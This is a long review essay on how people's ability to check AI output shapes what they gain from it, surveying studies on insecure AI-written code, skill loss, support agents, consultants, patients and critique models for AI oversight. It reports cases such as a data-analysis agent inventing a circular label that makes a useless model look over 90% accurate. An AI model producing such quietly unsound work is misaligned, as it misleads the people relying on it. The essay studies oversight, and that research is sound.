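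By contrast, models have matched or beaten human experts at some research tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic set AI agents to reduce ten measurable faults in other models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design experiments and interpret the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power, although the estimate is uncertain and the advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

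In both studies the agents could see their results and try something else, whereas *TASTE* requires a judgment without any results. Together they suggest that models are better at doing research than at judging it in advance, as Wei's law would predict. If so, an AI company could trust its agents to improve a measured score sooner than it could trust them to decide which safety problems are worth working on.

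This conclusion calls for caution because *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and no one has carried out the proposals to see whether the experts were right. A model with better judgement than theirs would also score badly. The experts agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and the 77% applies to pairs chosen partly because the researchers felt sure. A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had done little reasoning and could not search the web.

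Fable 5 also did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, scoring 69%. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one addressed it. Developers may be able to correct this specific fault.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that differences from human taste reflect more than preference. It compared models' research ideas with what scientists later published. Experts who did not know where the ideas came from judged those that matched nothing published later to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that were similarly hard to predict. The experts here were also judging the ideas without seeing them tested.

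### How far a weak model resembles a weak human

Weak models are good substitutes for human overseers when comparing methods. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls, which gave them far more judgements than they could have collected from people, and they tested every method with the same judges. If a method doesn't help any weak model, that is a reason to doubt it, but it doesn't prove the method would fail with people.

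The exact success rates transfer less well, because models and people make different mistakes. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched them. A model that reads one transcript and gives a verdict does no research, so it cannot make this mistake. But Kenton and colleagues' model judges often had a bias towards the first or the second answer, and may have preferred arguments written by models from their own family.

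Weak and strong models are also trained on much of the same text, so a weak judge may make the same mistake as a strong model where a person with different experience would not.

A human overseer, such as the head of a safety team, may be tired, behind schedule and hoping that the new system passes. A model judge in an experiment has no deadline or interest in the result, and the quality of its verdicts does not decline with fatigue. In these respects, the experiments probably make oversight look easier than it is.

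In other respects, the experiments make oversight look harder. The judges in these debates had only the transcript, while a human overseer can run the code, repeat an experiment or call a specialist. Kenton and colleagues suggest giving some of the models tools such as code execution, and repeating the work with human judges. If people judged the same debates, researchers could see which of the weak models' mistakes people also make.

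## Studies of novice and experienced programmers

Code is a good test of the claim because running a program reveals only some of its errors. Anyone can notice a crash or an obviously wrong total, but running the program usually won't reveal a security hole or a wrong assumption that leads to plausible numbers. If novices are limited mainly by their inability to check code, AI should help them a great deal in writing programs that work, but much less in writing programs that are secure or rest on sound assumptions.

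### Working code with security holes

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, ran an early test with 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates. Everyone had up to two hours for short security-related programming tasks and could search the web. Thirty-three could also use Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. The table gives the share of solutions without security mistakes, whether or not the program worked.

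| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the C language | 21% | 14% |

The group without AI had only 14 people, so one person's result changes its percentages by about 7 points. Across all five tasks, after adjustment for training and experience, the odds of a secure solution were about half as high with AI as without it (P = 0.056). The odds were also about half as high for people who had never taken a security course as for those who had.

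One participant's work shows how passing tests can mislead. Codex wrote a program for signing messages but left out a line that loads a necessary library. The participant used the error messages to find and fix the omission, wrote some tests, and submitted the program after it passed them, even though it was still insecure.

On every task, AI users also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. Those who trusted Codex most tended to have the worst results. On the folder task, AI users with insecure solutions gave Codex an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those with secure solutions. Most of the secure solutions differed a good deal from anything Codex had written.

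On three of the five tasks, AI users' programs also worked less often than the other group's, so some of the shortfall came from Codex being a weak model.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, using GPT-4o, and another task without it. On the harder task, 91% of the developers with Copilot produced a working program, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 45% in 62 minutes without it. None of the programs for either task was fully secure, even though the developers knew that the researchers would assess security.

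Few developers noticed when their solution was insecure. Developers called their solution insecure in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results match the prediction well. Copilot helped a lot with errors that a test run reveals and hardly at all with other errors. But it did not make security worse, because the developers missed the same flaws when they worked alone. Other experiments also conflict with Perry and colleagues' findings. Mousavi and colleagues cite one with 58 students in which AI raised the rate of critical security bugs by at most 10%, and another in which Copilot improved security on harder problems.

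The developers also got less help from Copilot because they rarely asked about security, which only two of the 44 deliberately raised. The researchers later returned to 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to review the code and improve its security. It corrected 13 of 14 programs that had used an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of those that failed to confirm they had reached the right server. It also missed three kinds of flaw in the harder task. Asking for a review takes much less expertise than finding the flaws, but a developer who cannot check the code does not know what the review has missed. The developer also has to act on the review. One asked Copilot for a security review, received useful suggestions and left the code as it was.

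### Programs that nobody reads

Some people now make software by vibe coding, which means describing what they want to an AI and using the result without reading the code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that unless the user asks for security, the AI's default output goes into use. It cites an audit in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by an early version of Copilot were vulnerable. Another audit looked at Copilot-generated snippets in public projects and found weaknesses in 29.5% of those in Python and 24.2% of those in JavaScript.

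These audits count flaws in code, so they do not show how many of them a careful reader would have removed. Newer models may also produce fewer flaws.

A user who can't find the flaws might ask the same AI to fix them. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) leaves open whether a non-expert could trust the result, but cites earlier research in which models fixed their own vulnerabilities about half the time. In the same research, starting the request with a simple security instruction reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56% with GPT-4o. If 40 programs in 100 would otherwise be vulnerable, and the instruction and the fixes worked this well and independently, about 9 would remain vulnerable. The user would be much better off, though still unable to tell which 9 were vulnerable. Anyone can copy a standard instruction, so it can replace some of the expertise a novice lacks.

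### Students who passed the tests

In programming courses, automatic graders do much of the checking. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in an introductory course write a program that reads a list of numbers and reports whether more of them are positive or negative. The students had 35 minutes and could use Copilot and ChatGPT. A grader ran each submission on a series of test cases and showed the students the results.

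Twenty of the 21 students succeeded, but ten struggled on the way. Some misunderstood the problem, some lost their train of thought when Copilot interrupted them, and some followed its suggestions in the wrong direction. These ten took 23 minutes on average and the other eleven took 12, going by the times recorded for each student. The ten accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, compared with about a quarter for the others, and had to rework or discard more of what they accepted. With so few students, the difference in acceptance rates is only suggestive.

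One student misread the task and began counting odd and even numbers, and Copilot then supplied nearly all the code for that wrong task. When the grader rejected the program, the student knew that something was wrong but, like the novices whose DNA cloning failed, didn't know what. The student spotted the mistake only after reading the instructions several more times.

Another student copied a loop-based program from ChatGPT and asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" With more help from ChatGPT, the student eventually got the program to pass all the grader's tests, which didn't check whether the student understood it.

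Despite its title, the paper by Prather and colleagues cannot show that AI widened the gap between students, because all of them had AI. The students who struggled tended to have lower grades, and some might have done even worse without it. The study does show that some students overestimated their own ability by the end.

### What people learn when an AI can write the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI affects how well people learn to understand code. They recruited 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library that none had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

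The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67% (P = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to check an AI's code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably gave them useful practice.

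AI saved so little time partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions to it. But it did help people finish. Four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it completed both.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
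|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

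People who asked for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, or better. The four who kept asking the AI to find their mistakes were the slowest and learned the least. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who were already lost may have been the most likely to ask the AI for fixes, so asking may not have caused their low scores.

Other experiments also suggest that how people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate results but made them worse at later work without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, by contrast, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. Again, it was mainly people who had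 used the assistant to explain concepts who benefited.

### How relying on AI can weaken checking

These results point to a possible loop. A programmer who hands work to an AI gets less practice at finding errors and so becomes worse at checking the AI's code. The next task is then harder to do alone, which gives the programmer a reason to hand it over too.

In the step model, a programmer who repairs four in five of the AI's errors succeeds 82% of the time on a twenty-step task if the AI gets 95% of steps right. If lack of practice reduces that share to one in two, success falls to 60%. The AI would then have to get 98% of steps right to bring success back to 82%. A rapidly improving AI could therefore hide the decline in the programmer's ability to repair errors, because results would stay the same while the programmer came to depend more on the AI.

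Only part of this loop has good experimental support. Shen and Tamkin found lower debugging scores after about half an hour of working with AI on a library that was new to the participants. They did not test whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, or whether lower scores lead people to rely more on AI later. The experiment by Perry and colleagues gives indirect evidence that weaker skills lead to more reliance. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of Codex's answers, compared with 7% for people with it. This compares different people, so it does not show that anyone's reliance grew over time.

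The loop would matter more for overseers than for most misusers, who may need to succeed only once and can do without lasting skills. An AI company needs people who can still find errors in AI-written code years from now, and some of those people may learn to program with an AI that writes most of their code.

### Speed, experience and time spent reviewing

Field experiments in companies seem at first to contradict the idea that skilled people gain more. Shen and Tamkin cite experiments by Cui and colleagues at major software companies, where access to an AI assistant raised developers' output by about 26%, and less experienced developers gained more. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, Copilot helped developers finish a small web server about 56% faster, and the less experienced again benefited more.

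Both results make sense if tests or other people do much of the checking. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, developers could see the automatic tests their program had to pass. Cui and colleagues measured output partly in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that another developer typically reviews before they take effect. A junior developer can therefore submit more work without being able to judge all of it, and the measured gain leaves out the reviewer's time. Experienced developers may also gain less because they already work quickly.

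*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from 22,000 developers that suggest a growing burden on reviewers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The data are observational, so other changes at these companies could be partly responsible.

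In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), including time spent reviewing.

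The developers checked the AI's code carefully. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, three quarters of them said they read every line, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time on the AI tasks that the researchers analysed in detail.

Reviewing took substantial time, but it does not explain the whole slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing takes 9% of the longer time, or about 11 minutes. Without any reviewing, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes. Developers also spent time prompting, waiting and making attempts they later abandoned. One wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before solving it by hand.

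The tools' unreliability was clearly a limit here. These developers could recognise bad code, but rejecting it still left them without good code. They also knew things about their projects that the AI lacked because nobody had written them down. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best, which fits the prediction that experts have less to gain.

Although the developers judged code well, they misjudged how the tools affected their own speed. Before the trial they expected AI to shorten tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Speed is harder to judge than whether code works, because a developer never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI.

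The slowdown may not have lasted. METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR calls the data only very weak evidence of how much AI now helps.

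Reviewing time has also become harder to measure. Developers often work on something else while an AI agent runs, and some told METR they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR gives no new figures for time spent reviewing, so the second experiment cannot show whether developers became faster because they checked less or because the tools made fewer mistakes.

### Finished analyses and sound ones

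Errors in data analysis are harder to catch by running the code, because faulty code can still produce a tidy chart and an impressive score. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company as they thought aloud while working on a data analysis task. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. The researchers classed eight as experts and twelve as novices, based on a survey of their data-science skills.

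Everyone had 30 minutes and the same AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, a fact included in the instructions. If a user only passed on the instructions, the agent invented a substitute label and predicted it from the same information it had used to create it. For example, it might label people who attend few meetings as likely to leave, then predict that label from the number of meetings they attend. Such a model can appear more than 90% accurate but give no information about who will leave.

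| Average score | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the analysis | 59% | 50% |
| Understanding of their own analysis | 51% | 22% |

The novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts'. Half of the novices produced a full analysis with example results, compared with only two of the eight experts. The experts more often broke the problem into parts, explored the data themselves and questioned the agent's choices, which took up much of their time.

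Expertise therefore made less difference to whether the work looked finished than to whether it was sound and whether the person could explain and defend it. The difference in understanding is large, but the difference in validity is small and could be due to chance. Two designers submitted complete analyses but couldn't answer any of the questions about how their models worked.

Expertise also did not guarantee good checking. Fifteen people got as far as building a model, and eleven of those models had the circular flaw. None of the eleven noticed, though four were experts. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided the problem. One expert handed the whole task to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Even people who know enough to find an error have to look for it, and the 30-minute limit discouraged them from doing so.

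Asking the AI to check its own work did not solve the problem. One novice had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked whether the analysis met all the requirements. Both handed in complete work that contained the flaw. The second novice had asked about completeness, so even an accurate answer would not have revealed an unsound method.

Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results afterwards, but their work was no better. Seven of the twelve novices supervised the agent less closely than they had said they usually did, and none supervised it more closely. An employer who relied on workers' own accounts would therefore overestimate how closely they supervise agents.

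In another part of the session, Ma and colleagues came close to testing the ability to check work separately from other skills. They gave everyone the same flawed plan and analysis to improve without AI, so skill at questioning a model could not affect the result. More than half of the participants caught most of the errors stated openly in the text, but almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. For example, none of the 20 professionals noticed that the analysis explained what a negative relationship would mean after reporting correlations of about −0.005, which is practically no relationship.

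## Field experiments and surveys in offices, medicine and science

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from several large studies of office workers. The least skilled workers gained the most from AI, although they should have been the worst at catching its mistakes.

### Support agents and professional writers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The assistant, built on the early model GPT-3, suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could ignore them. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents became faster, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but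 the quality of their work fell a little. In a 2023 version of the paper, the estimated gain for novice and low-skilled agents was 34%.

Noy and Zhang found a similar pattern in an experiment published in 2023. About 450 professionals with university degrees did two short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a brief report. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second task. It cut the average time by 40% and raised the quality, as judged by other professionals, by 18%. With ChatGPT, people who had written poorly on the first task closed much of the gap with the others on the second. Most of those who used ChatGPT handed in its text with little or no editing, so they improved without checking much.

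A defender of the claim can reply that the AI was reliable on these tasks, or that anybody could see whether the work was good. Both replies have some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the assistant's training data. This suggests that the assistant helped most by supplying knowledge the agent lacked. Customers could also tell the agent at once if a suggestion had failed. In the writing experiment, clarity and fluency earned most of the marks, and there were few facts to get wrong.

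Another part of the gain came from learning. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it. They had evidently picked up some of its methods, and learning them may also have made the agents better judges of its suggestions.

A later trial separated the quality customers can see from the quality they discover afterwards. For *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Chinese company Alibaba, which randomly gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support agents for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution at the start of the chat. Agents could send its text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

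| Outcome | Effect of access to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 8.2% shorter |
| Length of the chat | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer's rating, out of 5 | 0.042 points higher |
| Customers who gave 1 or 2 out of 5 | 1.2 percentage points fewer |
| Customers who came back with the same problem within three days | No clear change |

These effects look tiny partly because agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about 29% of their chats on an average day. If it helped only when they used it, each use raised the rating by about 0.15 points. But the assistant did not solve more problems, since customers were no less likely to return with the same one, as 38% of them did. That fits the reply that the gains come where quality is easy to see. Another explanation is that Alibaba's procedures largely determine what an agent can offer, so better advice might not have changed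 the outcome.

Agents with the lowest ratings before the trial gained most. The top fifth got worse, as their ratings fell and more of their customers came back. This was probably not because they trusted bad suggestions, since they used the assistant less than others did and were more sceptical of it. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly, and suspect that the tool disrupted a routine that already worked. Workers who can judge an AI's answers therefore may not benefit from having them.

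### Consultants and entrepreneurs who did worse

In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants one of two kinds of task, with or without GPT-4. On the first, developing and marketing a new product, consultants with below-average scores improved by 43% with GPT-4, and the others by 17%. The researchers chose the second because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet alone seemed to give the answer, but details in notes from staff interviews changed it.

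Consultants were less likely to reach the right recommendation with AI, even after a short course in how to prompt it. The share who got it right was 84.5% without AI, 70% with AI, and 60% with both AI and the course.

Most of the consultants could probably have checked the AI's answer. More than four in five of their colleagues solved the problem without AI, and random assignment made the groups similar in skill. At least 14 in every 100 consultants were therefore wrong with AI but would have been right without it. They could have checked the answer but didn't, or checked it badly. An writes that less skilled consultants were more likely to make this mistake. We would expect this if the ability to verify limits who gains from AI, but a comparison of consultants with and without AI does not show it.

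Otis and colleagues found losses in a harder setting. They ran a five-month trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, half of whom could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, while the rest received a standard business guide. On average the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained roughly 15% to 20%, and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost roughly 8% to 10%. (The figures differ between versions of the paper.)

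The explanation also changed. The first version suggested that struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. A later version found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, and attributed the difference to which advice they chose and how they carried it out. If the later account is right, poor questions were not the problem, but it is still unclear how much the owners differed in judging advice and how much in acting on it. Suppose the adviser tells two shopkeepers to cut their prices. One has healthy margins and wins customers, while the other was barely covering costs and now sells at a loss. The second shopkeeper may have failed to see that the advice did not suit the shop, or may have seen that the adviser's better suggestions, such as buying a freezer, were ones they couldn't afford.

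A trial could test whether struggling owners have more trouble judging advice or acting on it by asking owners to rate each piece of advice before they act, then giving some of them money or practical help to carry it out. If the help closed the gap, the limit was in acting on advice, but if struggling owners still chose worse advice, the limit was in judging it. Business advice is also slow to test, because sales rise and fall for many reasons and an owner may never learn whether a price cut was to blame for a drop.

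Some workers can judge an AI's decision but can't act on that judgement. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI at work. The doctors made the final decision themselves, but the bankers had to explain loan refusals to customers and answer for them, even though an automated system had made the decision. Better checking would be of little use to an overseer in that position without the power to overrule the system.

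### Patients, doctors and chatbots

A medical trial shows most clearly where right answers get lost. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public written scenarios about someone falling ill. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

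| Who answered | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The models alone, given the whole scenario | 95% |
| The models, at some point in a participant's conversation | About two thirds |
| Participants using the models, in their final answer | About a third |
| Control group, in their final answer | 47% |

The models chose the right course of action 56% of the time on their own. People who used them did so less than 44% of the time, no better than the control group.

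The table lets us roughly separate asking from judging. About 28 answers in every 100 were lost between the first row and the second because the right condition never came up in the conversation. Participants often described only some of the symptoms at first, since a person without medical training doesn't know, for example, that a stiff neck matters when the complaint is a headache. The models also contributed, because a good doctor would have asked about the neck.

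Participants lost about 33 more answers between the second row and the third because they left the right condition out of their final answer even though it had appeared on the screen. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were right. Nearly two fifths of the conditions that participants kept were right, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the list at random. Participants lost about as many answers through failures in judging the suggestions as through failures in asking.

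Telling people to trust the chatbot would not have solved the problem, because its suggestions were usually a mixture of right and wrong and people would still have had to know which of two to trust. Bean and colleagues' participants with a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than those without one. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, by contrast, novices with AI scored far above novices without it, though still far below the best models. One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary people already know something about common illnesses and can easily look up symptoms, while the biology novices started from almost nothing.

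The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might ask more questions and make fewer wrong suggestions, which would reduce both losses even if users did not improve.

Doctors did not do well either, although they should be much better at judging a diagnosis. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only their usual reference works, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have rejected good suggestions because they preferred their own first idea, which is under-reliance. But the researchers had written a careful prompt for the model, while the doctors had no training in prompting, and many probably asked it narrow questions as they would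 a search engine. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, later revised) concludes from both trials that expertise does not guarantee successful collaboration, and that researchers should study how people draw out, interpret and use a model's knowledge.

### Test-takers and students

In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) watched people with different levels of expertise question the same assistant. The participants used a business software product at work and answered questions from its certification exam, with ten minutes for each set of eight. In the analysis, the five novices scored 49%, the four intermediate users 56% and the four experts 68% on questions where they consulted the standard version of the assistant.

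Siyan and colleagues observed that experts were more likely to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements, which other users often missed. Experts mainly used it to confirm what they already thought. This is what the claim predicts, but nobody recorded how many errors each person saw and how many they caught. The experts also knew more of the answers beforehand, and because the study left out the three people who never used the assistant, it cannot show how much the others gained.

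One of the researchers first tried to answer each exam question with the assistant's help and discarded any they got wrong. A capable user could therefore answer every remaining question with the assistant, but the novices still missed half. The novices asked the assistant the most questions and often copied the exam's wording, although the instructions told them not to. Siyan and colleagues take the copying as a sign that novices could not break a problem into parts. That would mean they struggled to ask good questions, but 75 seconds per question also left them little time to read a long reply, let alone check it.

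The model's reliability seems to have mattered a great deal for mathematics students. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, which got only about half of the problems right. Others used a tutor version whose instructions contained the correct answers and teachers' advice on common mistakes. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than students who had only their books and notes, and the tutor group scored 127% higher.

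The researchers assigned classes to the two groups at random, so both groups had the same ability to check answers. The difference was that a teacher had checked the tutor's answers beforehand. The tutor also gave hints instead of solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reliability, but hints alone would be unlikely to raise practice scores that much. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The tutor group did about as well as students who had never had AI. As with programmers, people who let an AI do the work may end up less able to check it.

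There is less research on more advanced students. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, argues that doctoral programmes should directly examine the ability to evaluate mathematics, for instance by asking students to find the first false step in a flawed proof. Students can do well on a written exam by reproducing a rehearsed proof, even if they could not find the gap in someone else's. Glickenstein proposes such exams but does not test them. They would also produce the missing data, since a department could give students an AI's proofs, some valid and some not, and see whether the students who judge them best also gain most from using the AI.

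### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists know how to check an answer in their own field, so they are more often limited by time, money or laboratory space. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

About 44% also said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. According to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, 24% named physical experiments and data collection as their main constraint, the most common answer. In the physical sciences and engineering, the figure was 30%. If an AI proposes a hundred new proteins in an afternoon, a laboratory that can test ten a month would need ten months to test them all.

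A growing backlog does not prove that the new ideas are good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A laboratory that cannot test every hypothesis has to choose among them, which means judging AI output before any results exist. There is little evidence so far that models can make that choice well.

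In the same survey, scientists who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this average covers only the scientists who reported a saving, about three quarters of those surveyed. If the others saved nothing, the average for everyone is about five hours. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Codreanu says that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which for a seven-hour saving is more than an hour and three quarters.

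These are people's own estimates, and scientists could be making the same mistake as METR's programmers, who believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Hall also notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted frequent users of AI.

A measured time saving can also mislead if it comes from checking too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) takes its title from an efficiency engineer who shaved with two razors at once, saved 44 seconds and spent two minutes bandaging his throat. It models a worker who searches an AI's output for errors and stops when further searching is no longer worth the time. If the worker overestimates the AI's reliability by a factor of m, the net loss in minutes is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error.

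Suppose κ is ten minutes and the worker believes the AI makes a third as many errors as it really does, so m is 3. The worker stops checking about 11 minutes early and looks faster. But the errors that slip through take up about 20 minutes later, perhaps of somebody else's time, for a net loss of about 9 minutes. In the same model, a sensible worker with a better AI checks for less time and lets through no fewer errors, until the AI is so good that checking isn't worthwhile at all. This result assumes an ideal worker, and the paper's one experiment used AI reviewers, so the paper does not show that people behave this way.

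Checking can be worth the time when an AI's hypotheses sound equally convincing whether right or wrong. *When AI Does Science* (2025) audited KOSMOS, an AI system that analyses data and proposes discoveries by itself, on three hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. One held up well and the other two did not. The system had written all three fluently, which hid how uncertain they were. The audit exposed the weak ones by restating each claim so that data could contradict it, and by checking whether patterns arising by chance would have looked as good. A specialist would think to make that comparison, which a novice would probably miss.

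Scientists' conversations with AI suggest that they adjust how closely they supervise it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. The academics asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for greater scientific expertise. They may have found more mistakes in those answers, or cared more about them. The messages also leave out any checking done outside the chat, such as with a calculator or at the bench.

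Scientists may also limit their losses by choosing what to use AI for. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. Its main finding, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use the model most where it already performs well, not on the problems they call hardest. Knowing where a model is reliable is a kind of checking, done once for a whole class of tasks instead of for each answer. The consultants in the brand experiment could not choose their task, and the researchers had picked one on which the AI would fail.

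This caution has a drawback. Nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said that AI was steering their own work towards safer, more incremental projects. DeepTech深科技 describes these as questions with plenty of data, clear standards for an answer and results that are fairly easy to verify. Fewer than three in ten said that AI made them more willing to take on risky, unexplored projects. Surveys of time saved cannot detect this effect, because respondents do not report experiments they never began.

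## Tools that check for the user, and safeguards that rely on unchecked errors

If people gain less from AI because they cannot check its work, a tool that finds the errors for them should help. In 2022, OpenAI built an early one, a language model that writes short comments, called critiques, that each point out a flaw in an answer.

### Models that criticise answers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They asked writers to produce misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and to record the flaw. Other people then looked for problems, and some of them could see eight critiques from the model. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

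False alarms also increased, because people made more criticisms with the model's help and the proportion that were valid hardly changed. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid with help and 73% without. The published averages imply that people made about 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary with help and 0.23 without, and about 0.96 valid ones with help and 0.62 without. People edited only 15% of the model's critiques that they used.

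A model can also detect a flaw but fail to explain it. Saunders and colleagues picked the better of two answers either by asking their model whether each answer was flawed or by having people judge the critiques it wrote. The first method worked better, and the gap did not clearly shrink with larger models. An overseer who reads only the critiques may therefore miss problems that the model could have flagged.

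*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and rated critiques of the altered code. The model learned to write critiques that the contractors would rate highly.

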